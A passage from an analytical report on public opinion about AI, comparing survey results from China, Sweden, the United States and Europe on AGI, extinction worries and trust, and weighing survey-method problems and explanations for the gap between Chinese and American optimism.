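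Swedes gave nearly the opposite answer. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) asked the Swedish public when they expected several possible developments. Most people thought that each of these five would never happen: AGI, uncontrollable superintelligence, mass unemployment, a severe deterioration of democracy, and substantially better living standards. Most Swedes therefore reject both the great hopes and the great fears about AI, which is the clearest evidence of a public that sees AI as a normal technology.

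Swedish respondents fell into groups with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, nearly half, was optimistic about AI's benefits and only modestly concerned about its risks. The second largest expected medical advances but also saw a significant risk of mass unemployment, democratic decline and uncontrollable superintelligence. These results don't establish that Swedes and Americans think differently about AGI, because the two questionnaires differ so much and a campaign group commissioned one of them. A reliable comparison would require asking both populations the same question.

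No published survey reports when the Chinese public as a whole expects AGI. Corvino and Li (2024), in *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, note that public data on what people in China think about AI are rare. The existing data come from narrow groups. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, analysed 1,032 questionnaires completed in China between May and July 2021, many by people who had seen a link on the messaging app WeChat. Nearly three in ten respondents were AI scholars or developers. About three-quarters of respondents thought "strong AI", the questionnaire's term for both AGI and superintelligence, was achievable, but most ruled it out for the next ten years, and the date they chose most often was 2050. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what the same people would answer now.

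In a more recent survey of their own, from April 2024, Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students at Peking University and Tsinghua University, the two most prestigious in China. Half agreed that AI will one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third disagreed. Tsinghua's students, who study more science and said they knew more about AI, were more doubtful. Of all the students, 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm, so at least 30% held this view without agreeing that AI will become more intelligent than humans. The students don't represent China as a whole, but their answers show that Chinese optimism about AI doesn't have to depend on a belief in AGI.

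### Loss of control and human extinction

Poll results depend more on the question's wording when the outcome is more drastic. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI might "cause the end of the human race". In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were at least somewhat concerned. The share was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June, when only 16% of the 1,112 people polled were "very concerned".

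People can be concerned about a possibility they think is remote, just as they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Concern about AI specifically may also account for less of the number than it seems to. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned about the end of the human race through "a technology", when the question didn't name one. Either people think of AI when they hear the word "technology", or both questions pick up a general unease about where technology is heading.

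Fewer people commit themselves when asked about likelihood. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely named AI, hardly a higher share than among voters in general. A belief that barely affects what someone considers important is probably not a forecast of the kind Kokotajlo makes, although people can also believe in a danger and feel helpless about it.

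The share falls again when respondents have to compare AI with other dangers. The American questionnaire from August 2025, included in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%. Across the nine countries in the YouGov study, only 9–16% put robots or AI among their three. The three kinds of question thus produce figures of about 40%, 27% and 9–16% from publics that probably don't differ much. Readers therefore need to know which question was asked to interpret a figure for how many people think AI will destroy humanity.

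It is harder to tell from the polls how many people expect humans to lose control of AI without going extinct. In Germany, 49% worry that AI is gaining too much power, up five points in a year, according to Bitkom's *One in three uses AI at least once a week*. Some of them may be thinking of machines that escape human control, and others of banks and employers that leave too many decisions to software, a problem that a normal technology can cause. In the Future of Life Institute's American survey, two-thirds put the chance of "significant harm to humanity" above 60% if companies develop advanced AI without proper safeguards. Because the question assumes that safeguards are missing, even someone who is sure that there will be safeguards could give that answer.

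A condition of this sort may also explain why the two Chinese studies seem to disagree about extinction. Zeng and Sun's question took strong AI as given, and 68% of their respondents thought it would pose an existential risk to humans. Since 77% wanted it developed anyway, over 40% held both views, unless many people skipped one of the questions. Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the human race, without assuming that it would become so powerful, and only 17% were worried. The students also ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction. But when they had to choose the most worrying risk from AI itself, more of them chose extinction than any other risk except surveillance and the loss of privacy. Neither study's sample represents the Chinese public, and no national survey there has included a question about extinction.

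## Can the Chinese results be compared with the others?

Ipsos found a 47-point gap between China (85%) and the United States (38%) on the benefits of AI. This is probably the best-known finding about public opinion on AI, but there are several reasons to be careful with it. The Chinese people who answer Ipsos' questionnaire may differ from those who don't. They may give the answer that seems safe, agree with statements out of habit, or mean something other than enthusiasm when they agree. Researchers can roughly estimate how much of the gap most of these errors could explain.

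### Who answers in China

Ipsos considers its respondents in the United States and most of Europe representative of adults under 75, but says those in China are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the general population.

Pollsters try to correct such samples with quotas. For example, they stop accepting young graduates once they have enough. This doesn't always work. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, used quotas to make an online sample of 1,602 people resemble China's internet users, but their respondents were still younger and better educated than those users.

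People without internet access do seem to view AI less favorably. In the *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), which Gallup conducted in 121 countries for the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, 44% of people with internet access thought AI would mostly help people in their country, compared with 28% of those without. If Ipsos' panel misses a quarter of Chinese adults, and they are also 16 points less positive than the rest, the figure for the whole country would be 81% instead of 85%.

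Even if the panel fairly represented only half of Chinese adults, and nobody in the other half saw more benefits than drawbacks, the national figure would be 42.5%, still above the American one. More realistically, if the missing half answered as Americans do, China's figure would be about 62%, and the gap would be half as large as Ipsos reports. The make-up of the sample could therefore exaggerate the difference between the countries a good deal, but it is very unlikely to account for all of it.

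### How a list experiment detects hidden opinions

The Chinese government promotes AI as a national priority, so respondents may worry that criticizing AI will look like criticizing the government. Praising AI for that reason would be preference falsification, which means giving the answer that seems safe or expected instead of one's real view.

Researchers can estimate how common this is with a list experiment, in which no one has to reveal a particular opinion. Nicholson and Huang randomly divided respondents into groups. One group saw a list of four kinds of people (neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police) and reported how many they trusted, but not which ones. Another group saw the same list with "the central government" added.

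Suppose the first group trusts 2.1 items on average and the second group 2.8. Because people were assigned to the lists at random, both groups should trust the four original items about equally, so the extra 0.7 must come from the government. Adding the government raises the count by one only for people who trust it, so an average increase of 0.7 means that about 70% do. If 90% say they trust the government when an interviewer asks directly, direct questioning overstates trust by 20 points.

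A respondent who answers "three" does not reveal which three items on the list they trust. But someone who trusted every item would reveal that by giving the full count, which is a good reason to include drug users, whom few people trust.

In the spring 2018 survey, 90% of respondents said they trusted the central government when asked directly, while the list experiment put the share at 77%. The difference of about 14 points is uncertain because people also vary in how much they trust their neighbours and the police, which makes the list estimate less precise. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 97%, so this experiment alone can't rule out that respondents answered the direct question honestly.

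Other online experiments in China have found more falsification. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) found 16 to 22 points for several measures of support for the regime. Nicholson and Huang cite 25 points from the version published in 2019, and 28 points for trust in national leaders from a 2018 experiment by Li, Shi and Zhu. In online surveys from 2020, agreement that China's system of government is the best was about 35 points lower in a list experiment than when people were asked directly.

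The only one of these experiments with a nationally representative sample produced the lowest estimate. The political scientist Wenfang Tang included a list experiment in the World Values Survey's face-to-face interviews in China in 2012–13, and found that people overstated their trust in the central government by 4 points. Nicholson and Huang suggest that the later figures are higher partly because the kinds of survey differed and partly because the question had become more sensitive by 2018.

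### How much of the gap could be self-censorship?

None of these experiments asked about AI, but they give a rough limit on how much of the gap exaggeration could explain. If Chinese respondents exaggerated the benefits of AI by 28 points, as much as they exaggerated their trust in national leaders, and Americans didn't exaggerate at all, China's 85% would fall to 57% and the gap with the United States would shrink from 47 points to 19. The gap would be 12 points if Chinese respondents exaggerated by 35 points, and 43 if they exaggerated by 4. For it to disappear, more than half of the Chinese respondents who said they saw more benefits than drawbacks would have to be hiding a different opinion.

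The same calculation weakens some of the other findings more. Subtracting 28 points reduces the 55-point gap that Edelman found in trust in AI to 27 points, and the 37-point gap in enthusiasm for its growing use to nine. The 27-point gap in the Melbourne study's measure of willingness to trust AI disappears. The claim that Chinese people are more willing to rely on AI is therefore less well supported than the claim that they see more benefits in it.

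The errors can also add up. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Online panels in China tend to overrepresent all of these groups except women, so a high estimate of self-censorship may be accurate for the panel even if it is too high for the country. If panel respondents exaggerate by 28 points but represent only half of Chinese adults, and the other half answer as Americans do, about 10 points of the gap with the United States remain.

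But 28 points is probably far too much for a question about AI, since people can say that chatbots have drawbacks without criticizing any leader. People exaggerate more on some subjects than on others. In Nicholson and Huang's experiments, respondents overstated their trust in local government by about 5 points and their support for abolishing the president's term limit by 23. The limit had been abolished only weeks before the survey began.

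Chinese respondents also give many unwelcome answers about AI. Four in ten told Ipsos that it makes them nervous, and about half of workers expected it to replace them in their current job. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup could not ask people in China in 2021 whether they had experienced discrimination. It did ask them whether AI would help or harm the country, which suggests that AI was the less sensitive subject.

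Avoiding a question is another sign of fear. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) compares how often people in different countries decline to answer questions about their government. In many authoritarian states they do so no more often than in democracies, which casts doubt on the idea that most people there only pretend to support the regime. This is less reassuring about China, where nobody can compete for the top office in an election, because the paper reports more self-censorship in such countries.

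On AI, though, Chinese respondents don't seem unusually reluctant to answer. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 28% of them had no opinion or didn't know whether AI would help or harm, the same share as in Sweden and about the same as in Denmark and Norway. This comparison can't identify people who chose "help" because they were afraid to answer otherwise.

Some exaggeration may come from a wish to please. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adapt their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than people who don't. Such people might also praise AI to a pollster if that seems the proper thing to do, even if they don't fear punishment.

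### Agreeing out of habit

Some people agree with survey statements regardless of their content, out of politeness or to finish quickly. This tendency, called acquiescence, is more common in some countries than in others. It could inflate the Chinese figure because Ipsos asks people whether they agree with a statement.

But people who agree with everything would also agree that AI makes them nervous, and only 40% of Chinese respondents did. At most 40 in every 100 can therefore be agreeing out of habit. If Ipsos excluded all of them, 45 of the remaining 60 would still see more benefits than drawbacks. That is 75%, or 37 points more than in the United States. The real effect of habitual agreement must be smaller, because this calculation assumes that everyone who reported being nervous was agreeing out of habit.

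People also use rating scales differently. Some choose the ends, some stay near the middle, and some give high marks to almost everything. Edelman measured trust in AI on a nine-point scale and counted a six, even one given out of politeness, the same as a nine. China scored 33 points higher than the United States on Edelman's index of trust in institutions and 55 points higher on trust in AI. If a habit of giving high marks caused the whole 33-point gap, it could also explain more than half of the 55-point gap. That assumption is extreme, because many Chinese people may really trust their institutions more than Americans trust theirs.

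Pollsters can avoid acquiescence by making people choose between two opposite statements. Edelman asked a question of this kind about working lives, and China led the United States by 31 points, a much smaller lead than on trust but still large.

### What people mean when they agree

An honest answer can still be misleading if the question has more than one meaning. Zilan Qian argues in Asterisk that people may agree that AI has "more benefits than drawbacks" because they are excited about it, or because they believe it is inevitable and they must not miss it. Qian compares this with learning English, which many Chinese people considered beneficial because it stood for modernization and the future, even if they had little practical use for it. The word "trust" is just as ambiguous, since people who say they trust AI may mean that its answers are reliable, or only that it will bring opportunities.

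Qian's argument makes it less clear what the 85% figure measures, but doesn't show that the figure is wrong. Questions about feelings can help clarify this, since people who use AI only for fear of being left behind have little reason to call themselves enthusiastic or passionate about its growing use, as 54% of Chinese respondents did in the Edelman survey. The roughly one-third who chose "comfortable" fit Qian's description better. On enthusiasm alone, China is still 37 points ahead of the United States, and Qian accepts that some of the Chinese enthusiasm is genuine.

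The Ipsos statement also doesn't specify who benefits. Qian points out that people can think AI is good for the nation and still expect it to harm them personally. Gallup found similar distinctions elsewhere when it tested new questions about AI on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in late 2025. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes a British participant who wasn't very worried for themselves but did worry about people starting their careers.

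Gallup had planned to ask whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, but many participants in its tests felt both, so in the final questionnaire it asks about each feeling separately. The tests also showed that most people think of chatbots when they hear "AI", and that an abstract definition confuses them. Gallup now names specific tools, which vary by country. Ipsos' phrase "products and services using artificial intelligence" may likewise make Chinese and American respondents think of different products. If so, part of the gap between their answers comes from differences in the products they have in mind.

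### Chinese answers from random samples

The World Risk Poll avoids two of these problems. In its early editions, Gallup chose respondents at random and asked whether AI would "mostly help or mostly harm" people in their country over the next 20 years, so respondents could not simply agree out of habit.

The first edition of the World Risk Poll, from 2019, covered 142 countries. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) reports that 59% of people in China expected AI to mostly help and 9% expected it to mostly harm. In North America 41% expected help and 47% harm, and in Europe 38% and 43%. According to Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd’s Register World Risk Poll Snapshot*, China had the lowest share of pessimists of all the countries, while France had 52%.

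For the 2021 edition, Lloyd's Register Foundation again describes Gallup's samples as randomly selected and nationally representative. The last column of this table leaves out people who chose neither help nor harm:

| | Mostly help (%) | Mostly harm (%) | "Help" as a share of those who chose either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | 56 | 13 | 81 |
| **Japan** | 62 | 13 | 83 |
| **Sweden** | 58 | 14 | 81 |
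| **Finland** | 67 | 19 | 78 |
| **Germany** | 59 | 20 | 75 |
| **United States** | 32 | 34 | 48 |

Chinese and American opinion also differed in these surveys, by 24 points among all respondents and by 33 among those who chose help or harm, so neither online panels nor acquiescence can have created the gap. These surveys don't rule out preference falsification, although Tang's small estimate of it also came from a random sample.

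However, China did not stand out from Germany or the Nordic countries. The rest of Europe was less hopeful. In northern and western Europe as a whole, 48% expected AI to help and 27% expected it to harm, while in southern Europe the figures were 44% and 35%. On this question, China was one of several optimistic countries, and the United States was the exception among the six in the table.

The German result is hard to reconcile with the Ipsos surveys. In 2022, also before ChatGPT, Ipsos found that only 37% of Germans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, 22 points below the share who had told Gallup that AI would mostly help. Germans may have expected AI to be good for their country in the long run while having a low opinion of the products they already knew. The gap between China and Germany depends far more on the question asked than the gap between China and the United States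 does.

The random samples have weaknesses too. In North America the typical response rate in 2019 was only 6%, and those who took part may not have been typical. The answer options also changed. In 2021, 22% of people worldwide said they had no opinion, an answer that Neudert and colleagues don't list for 2019. This may partly explain why the share of Americans who expected harm fell from 48% to 34%. In both years Gallup described AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions. Most people wouldn't describe a chatbot that way, so the results are a poor guide to what people think of today's AI.

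Newer results from the World Risk Poll would not have the same advantage. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) says that in 2023 and 2025 Gallup surveyed people in China through commercial online panels that anyone could choose to join, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. In 2025 China was the only one of 140 countries where it did so. Gallup is asking its new questions about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026. If it uses online panels in China again, the Chinese answers will be open to the same doubts as Ipsos's.

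## Why do Chinese respondents welcome AI?

Survey error probably explains only part of the gap between Chinese and American opinion. Writers attribute the rest to rising living standards, the Chinese state's control over how people hear about AI, free and useful products, and a fear of being left behind. All four could apply at once, even to the same person. It still matters which is strongest, because people who like AI for its usefulness might turn against it if they lost their jobs to it, while people who use it out of fear would probably become more determined to keep using it.

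Any explanation must account for the fact that Chinese respondents also see risks in AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, they rated AI's benefits at 5.24 and its risks at 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 7, both above the midpoint. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative household survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, found that those who were generally inclined to trust automated technology saw both more benefits and more risks in AI than others did. The researchers call this attitude "vigilant trust".

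### Technology and rising living standards

The most familiar explanation is that technology has made life in China much better, so people expect AI to do the same. Selina Xu, a technology analyst, writes in *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* (The Ideas Letter) that some older people who once used food ration coupons now pay by phone. Middle-aged technology entrepreneurs told Xu they grew up eating meat once a year.

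China has changed very quickly. As Asterisk notes, it had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it in 2025, about six times as much as the European Union had in 2023. Most Chinese people never had a credit card and went straight from cash to mobile payments. *The East-West AI divide*, a New York Times article reprinted in Malaysia's The Star, quotes a Chinese writer whose grandmother once walked five hours to get a clock so that her children could get to school on time. Delivery drones now fly over her flat.

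The survey evidence for this explanation is indirect. Flanders and Nungsari found that general optimism about science and technology was the strongest and most consistent predictor of a favourable view of AI across their 24 country samples. People may be optimistic because technology has improved their lives, but they could also have learned that optimism at school or from newspapers, and the result doesn't show which.

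The main problem with attributing this optimism to memories of poverty is that Edelman found almost the same level of trust in AI in every Chinese age group. If those memories mattered most, older people should be keener on AI than those who grew up with smartphones and now face a youth unemployment rate of nearly 17%. The finding doesn't refute the explanation, since parents pass on their experience and the older people who fill in online surveys are probably those who have benefited most from technology. But it suggests that personal memory can't be the whole cause.

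### National renewal and limits on criticism

Chinese schoolchildren learn about the "Century of Humiliation", which began with the Opium Wars of the nineteenth century. In this account, the Qing government missed the industrial revolution, and foreign powers with better technology defeated and plundered the country. Pupils also learn the saying, adapted from Stalin, that those who fall behind get beaten. *Engineering nationalism*, a text analysis of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, finds that the newspaper links this history of defeat to a promised national rejuvenation.

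AI fits easily into such a story. *Chinese state media drums up support for country's AI development initiatives* (Jiang) describes a People's Daily article that predicted a new industrial revolution driven by generative AI, though the newspaper also urged caution and regulation. In August 2025 the government published a plan, called AI+, for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The same month, Zhang and Huo (2025) reminded readers of the People's Daily that President Xi Jinping wanted China to be self-reliant in AI and to concentrate on applying it. Foreigners sometimes reinforce the story. Xu was reminded of the Opium Wars when the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

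Researchers have found that the Chinese press covers AI favourably. In a content analysis described in the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), Van Noort found national pride and optimism throughout Chinese state-aligned media, and almost no mention of risk. In *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), Piper and Pearman used language models to classify English-language newspaper articles from January 2022 to September 2024. About 13% of the articles on AI in the South China Morning Post and China Daily were negative, compared with 33% in four North American newspapers.

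The two newspapers from China seem to cover AI less negatively than other subjects. Piper and Pearman's results imply that about a quarter of the newspapers' articles on other topics were negative, nearly twice the share for AI. The comparison is rough because the researchers seem to have asked the language models how each story portrayed AI, even when AI was not its main subject. Few people in mainland China rely on English-language newspapers, so Van Noort's finding is more relevant.

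Besides promoting AI, the state limits criticism of it. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026), by the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang, lists articles that censors have removed, including calls for the government to allow foreign AI tools, questions about whether China was becoming an "AI island", and warnings that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticized facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and later a planned national system of online identification. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

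Censorship can produce favourable poll results in two ways. People may know the objections to AI and keep quiet about them, which is preference falsification. Or they may never come across the objections, so their approval is sincere but poorly informed. List experiments cannot detect the second effect, because these respondents are not hiding an opinion.

Wang also describes an effect on organizations. In the United States, digital rights groups, trade unions, parents' organizations and environmental activists turn private complaints about AI into campaigns and lawsuits. In China, the government has crushed most such independent groups since Xi came to power in 2012. An American who has never thought much about chatbots may therefore hear from a parents' group that they are dangerous to children, while a Chinese parent who already worries about this may never learn that others do too. Wang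 concludes that the lack of visible resistance hardly reflects a genuine consensus. This is right about protest, but polls are separate evidence, and the gap between the two countries' polls is too large for silence alone to explain.

State control may even reassure people. Some Chinese parents told the New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit anything harmful. *Beyond Risk Reduction* similarly suggests that people who trust the authorities to keep AI safe may use it freely even if they know about its risks, much as drivers may go faster when they wear seat belts.

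Trust in institutions is linked to which AI people prefer. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Those with more trust in institutions felt more warmly attached to the Chinese model DeepSeek than to ChatGPT, and this preference was weaker among those with less trust. In interviews with 20 Shanghai residents for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, 17 preferred Chinese tools, and a teacher compared choosing one to "supporting our own team". All of these people already used AI, so neither study shows whether national pride makes people welcome it in the first place.

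The main weakness of this explanation is that researchers have measured what the state says much better than how it affects listeners. State messages don't always persuade people. In January 2026, state media remade "New Boy", a 1999 pop song that celebrated Windows 98, as "New Bot", a song about AI and robots. According to Asterisk, the remake flopped and people kept listening to the original. Chinese respondents are also well aware of risks that, according to Van Noort, state-aligned media hardly mention.

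### Free and practical products

Chinese respondents may also welcome AI because they use it in everyday life. Chinese companies have put AI into map and shopping apps and offer medical chatbots that help patients avoid hospital queues. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen cities. Most of the leading Chinese models are free, and The Star reports that companies have given away money and luxury cars to get people to download their apps. They do this because Alibaba, ByteDance and the delivery company Meituan are competing for the same users. According to Xu, more than 600 million people in China now use generative AI, well over twice as many as a year earlier.

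American companies also sell useful products, but many of their leaders talk about AGI and the end of work. Elon Musk has predicted that AI and robots will make work optional and money irrelevant. The head of the Chinese robot maker Unitree says in interviews that he builds humanoid robots because it makes money. If people form their idea of AI from what its makers say, Americans are more likely than the Chinese to see it as something that will transform society rather than as a useful product.

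State control may also partly explain the modest, practical tone of Chinese AI companies. Wang argues that their founders leave the large questions to the state because they have seen what happens to businessmen who seem too independent, such as Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, who disappeared from public view after criticizing financial regulators.

*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found, in a survey of 934 Chinese adults, that people who used generative AI more often also trusted it more. Trust accounted for about 9% of the variation in how often people used it, after adjusting for age, education and similar factors. Use may build trust, or people who already trust AI may use it more, and a single survey can't separate the two. The trust measure is also unusual because three of its ten statements are about whether respondents *would*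 trust AI more if it explained itself or gave its sources, and a sceptic could agree with all three.

Evidence from the United States suggests that using AI does not by itself make people approve of it. Young Americans use AI a great deal, but in a Gallup poll that Xu cites, only 18% of them felt hopeful about it. Today's free chatbots also can't have caused the gap between the two countries, because random-sample surveys in 2019 and 2021 had already found Chinese respondents far more hopeful about AI than Americans, before anyone in either country could use ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Earlier products such as mobile payments may have contributed to the gap, but then this explanation becomes hard to distinguish from the one about living standards.

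### Fear of missing the last bus

China's modernization made many people richer but ruined others. Drawing on this history, Zilan Qian argues in an Asterisk essay that the apparent enthusiasm for AI is partly a habit people learned from the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

Under central planning, a state-enterprise worker's *danwei*, or work unit, provided housing, medical care, childcare and a pension as well as a job, and often a circle of friends and a spouse. When China moved to a market economy, many state enterprises lost money, and by 1997 the state had decided to keep the strategic ones and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. The slogan was "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. The northeast suffered most. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial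 workers were out of work by the late 1990s.

The government offered retraining, tax relief and living allowances, but the money was often too little or never arrived. Foreign companies were hiring at the time, but they wanted graduates and young rural migrants, and most of the laid-off workers were in their forties and fifties.

Meanwhile the economy of the Pearl River Delta, near Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Because some people grew rich while others lost everything, people could easily conclude that the losers were lazy or useless. Villagers in rural Liaoning, in the northeast, told the anthropologist Xiang Biao that they looked down on neighbours who had failed to find work abroad. The state encouraged this view by presenting each change as inevitable and urging individuals to seize the opportunity. In 2019 a state newspaper warned that "when the era discards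 you, it will not even say goodbye".

Xiang calls the result a "last bus" mentality. People come to believe that the present opportunity may be the last one and that anyone who misses it will never catch up, so they rush to take it without being sure where it will lead.

Qian describes a series of rushes to learn or adopt something new. Around 2000, tens of thousands of people gathered in stadiums to shout English phrases. In the late 2010s, millions rushed to learn programming but found fewer and fewer jobs. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses because they were afraid of becoming obsolete. In 2026, thousands of people, including pensioners and housewives, queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its user's phone or computer. The state had repeatedly warned that the program was a security risk, so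 in this case at least they were not following official instructions.

On this argument, the same fear could have opposite effects in China and the United States. Imagine an accountant who expects AI to take over most of her work. If she thinks a union or a new law could prevent this, she may join a campaign against it. If she is sure that nothing can, her best course is to learn the software before her colleagues do, and a pollster who sees her studying AI will probably record her as an enthusiast. If the argument is right, the two countries differ less in how much people fear AI than in whether they think anyone can stop it.

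Some survey results fit this account. Qian mentions a poll in which 95% of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed that it would replace jobs, so at least 44% gave both answers. *Beyond Risk Reduction* found that, in some contexts, people who saw greater risks in AI were more willing to adopt it. We would expect this if fear leads people to adopt AI, although the paper suggests other reasons, such as confidence in government protection.

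Ipsos found that 79% of Chinese respondents and 49% of Americans use AI tools that they don't always trust. This 30-point difference may mean only that more people in China use AI, so it isn't strong support for Qian's view that people there feel they have no choice. In the Melbourne study, as Qian reports it, 88% of Chinese respondents and 48% of Americans intentionally use AI. The surveys reached different people, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that almost everyone who uses AI, in either country, has some doubts about it.

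People can also use a tool they don't fully trust without fearing it. One person whom Lai and colleagues interviewed at a Chinese high school used AI drafts for unimportant work but checked specialized answers against academic sources. This is a sensible way to treat a tool that makes mistakes, and people like this would also tell Ipsos that they use AI they don't always trust.

There are other reasons to be cautious about Qian's argument. Only 250,000 people paid for AI courses in 2023, about one for every 2,400 people who now use generative AI in China. Qian points out that Americans also buy AI courses and crowd into AI events, and the closure of state factories in China can't explain their behaviour. Fear of being left behind could explain why people use AI, but it is a weaker explanation for why about half of Chinese respondents told Edelman they were enthusiastic or passionate about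 it.

Qian thinks enthusiasm is most likely to be real among people who prospered in the 1990s. The essay's most convincing claim is a modest one, that a person can find AI useful and also feel unable to refuse it. Xu is more inclined to believe in Chinese optimism, but also describes most people as embracing AI while worrying that they will become obsolete if they don't master it quickly enough.

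### Dissent in China

Chinese people do object to AI, usually when it threatens a particular livelihood or causes a specific harm. In 2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu, and wrote in a letter that ordinary taxis were "on the brink of extinction". Their message spread across the country, but the use of driverless taxis continued to grow.

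Workers have had more success through the legal system. Wang reports that a Chinese court ruled it illegal for a company to dismiss an employee because AI had taken over his job. In 2025, according to Xu, labour-arbitration authorities decided that companies must retrain or reassign workers before replacing them with AI. The public discussed the court case widely, which Wang thinks was possible because the ruling could be presented as responsible government. The state wants to avoid unrest over unemployment, so complaints about jobs can be consistent with official policy, unlike complaints about surveillance.

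After a trip to China in 2026, Xu had the impression that people there fear losing their jobs to AI less than Americans do. This is hard to reconcile with the Ipsos figures, in which about half of Chinese workers expect AI to replace them. Perhaps many of them expect to find other work, or speak more freely to a pollster than to a visitor.

Artists and performers have objected too. When ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a program that makes realistic videos, some Chinese creators were uneasy, and Feng Ji, the founder of a leading game developer, foresaw "unprecedented challenges" for intellectual property law. The film director Jia Zhangke, however, made a short film with the program and said he wasn't worried about technology replacing movies. The streaming company iQIYI drew widespread criticism for licensing the likenesses of real actors for AI-generated shows. One participant in the interviews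 by Lai and colleagues distrusted generative AI altogether because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission.

The Star reports that a Chinese feminist group found tutorials for making sexually explicit deepfakes (fake images of real people) circulating openly on social media. The group said its attempts to report the images had failed.

Some criticism is about the state's influence on AI. A lawyer in the Shanghai interviews complained that Chinese chatbots seem to have a "cultural or political filter" and answer questions about the government's shortcomings with stock phrases. A graduate student preferred DeepSeek for most purposes because the data would stay in China, but she used ChatGPT for complaints about her university so that the Chinese government would not find out. People this careful with chatbots may also be guarded in their survey answers.

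Online criticism is harder to measure. Lai and colleagues collected 595,403 posts about generative AI from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, and used language models to classify those about its effects on society. Between January 2023 and August 2024, people came to write less about work and productivity and more about education and emotional relationships with chatbots, but the balance of positive and negative posts did not change systematically. The collection will miss posts that censors had already deleted, so it reflects what people are allowed to say about AI more reliably than what they think.

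### Telling the explanations apart

A national average can't separate these explanations, since each of them was devised to account for the same high figure. They do lead to different expectations about which people in China should like AI most, and about how they should answer more precise questions:

| | Northeast compared with Pearl River Delta | The same people before and after they start using AI | "Would you be glad if nobody used AI?" |
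|---|---|---|---|
| **Living standards** | More approval in the delta | Little change | Mostly no |
| **State messages** | Little difference | Little change | Mostly no |
| **Useful products** | More approval wherever use is higher | Approval rises | Mostly no |
| **Fear of being left behind** | More worry in the northeast, similar use | Use rises but worry remains | Often yes |

The regional comparison is the easiest to make. *Beyond Risk Reduction* is based on the Chinese Social Mentality Survey, which reached more than 10,000 people through a random sample of households. That should be enough to compare the northeast with the southern coast. The comparison would test the argument about living standards better than it would test Qian's, because Qian believes the "last bus" mentality has spread from the northeast to the rest of the country. Comparing respondents by age could also help, if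 researchers asked older people whether they or their parents had lost a job in the 1990s.

The question in the last column would test Qian's argument most directly. People who like AI for what it does would be sorry to lose it even if everyone else lost it too, while people who use it only to keep up with their colleagues would be relieved. No published survey seems to have asked Chinese respondents this question, or whether they think their country could slow AI down if its people wanted to. The second question would be worth asking in the United States too, because Qian's explanation depends on Americans believing they have a choice.

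To measure the effect of useful products, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or give some people free access to an AI tool and compare them with others who had to wait. The effect of state messages is the hardest to isolate, because nearly everyone in China has grown up with them. Researchers could show some respondents critical reports about AI that rarely circulate in China and then ask what they think of AI. If their approval fell sharply, lack of information would be part of the explanation. However, a researcher in China might have trouble getting permission for this experiment.

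## Why are Americans and Britons more negative than continental Europeans?

Americans and Britons are more likely than continental Europeans to think that AI does harm, while many continental Europeans take neither side. Comparisons between China and "the West" often omit this difference. Commentators have offered several explanations for it, but they haven't tested most of them.

### The gap in two polls

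A YouGov poll in August 2025 compared the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia with Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In the United States and Britain, 38–39% had an unfavourable view of AI and 25% a favourable one. In Spain, 37% were positive and 21% negative.

YouGov also asked about AI's effects so far in 17 areas of life. The net score for each area is the share who see a positive effect minus the share who see a negative one. On job security, Britain scored −56, Italy +6 and Spain +10. On creative culture, Britain scored −25, Italy +17 and Spain +30. But all nine countries had clearly positive scores for healthcare, so Britons don't rate AI's effects negatively in every area.

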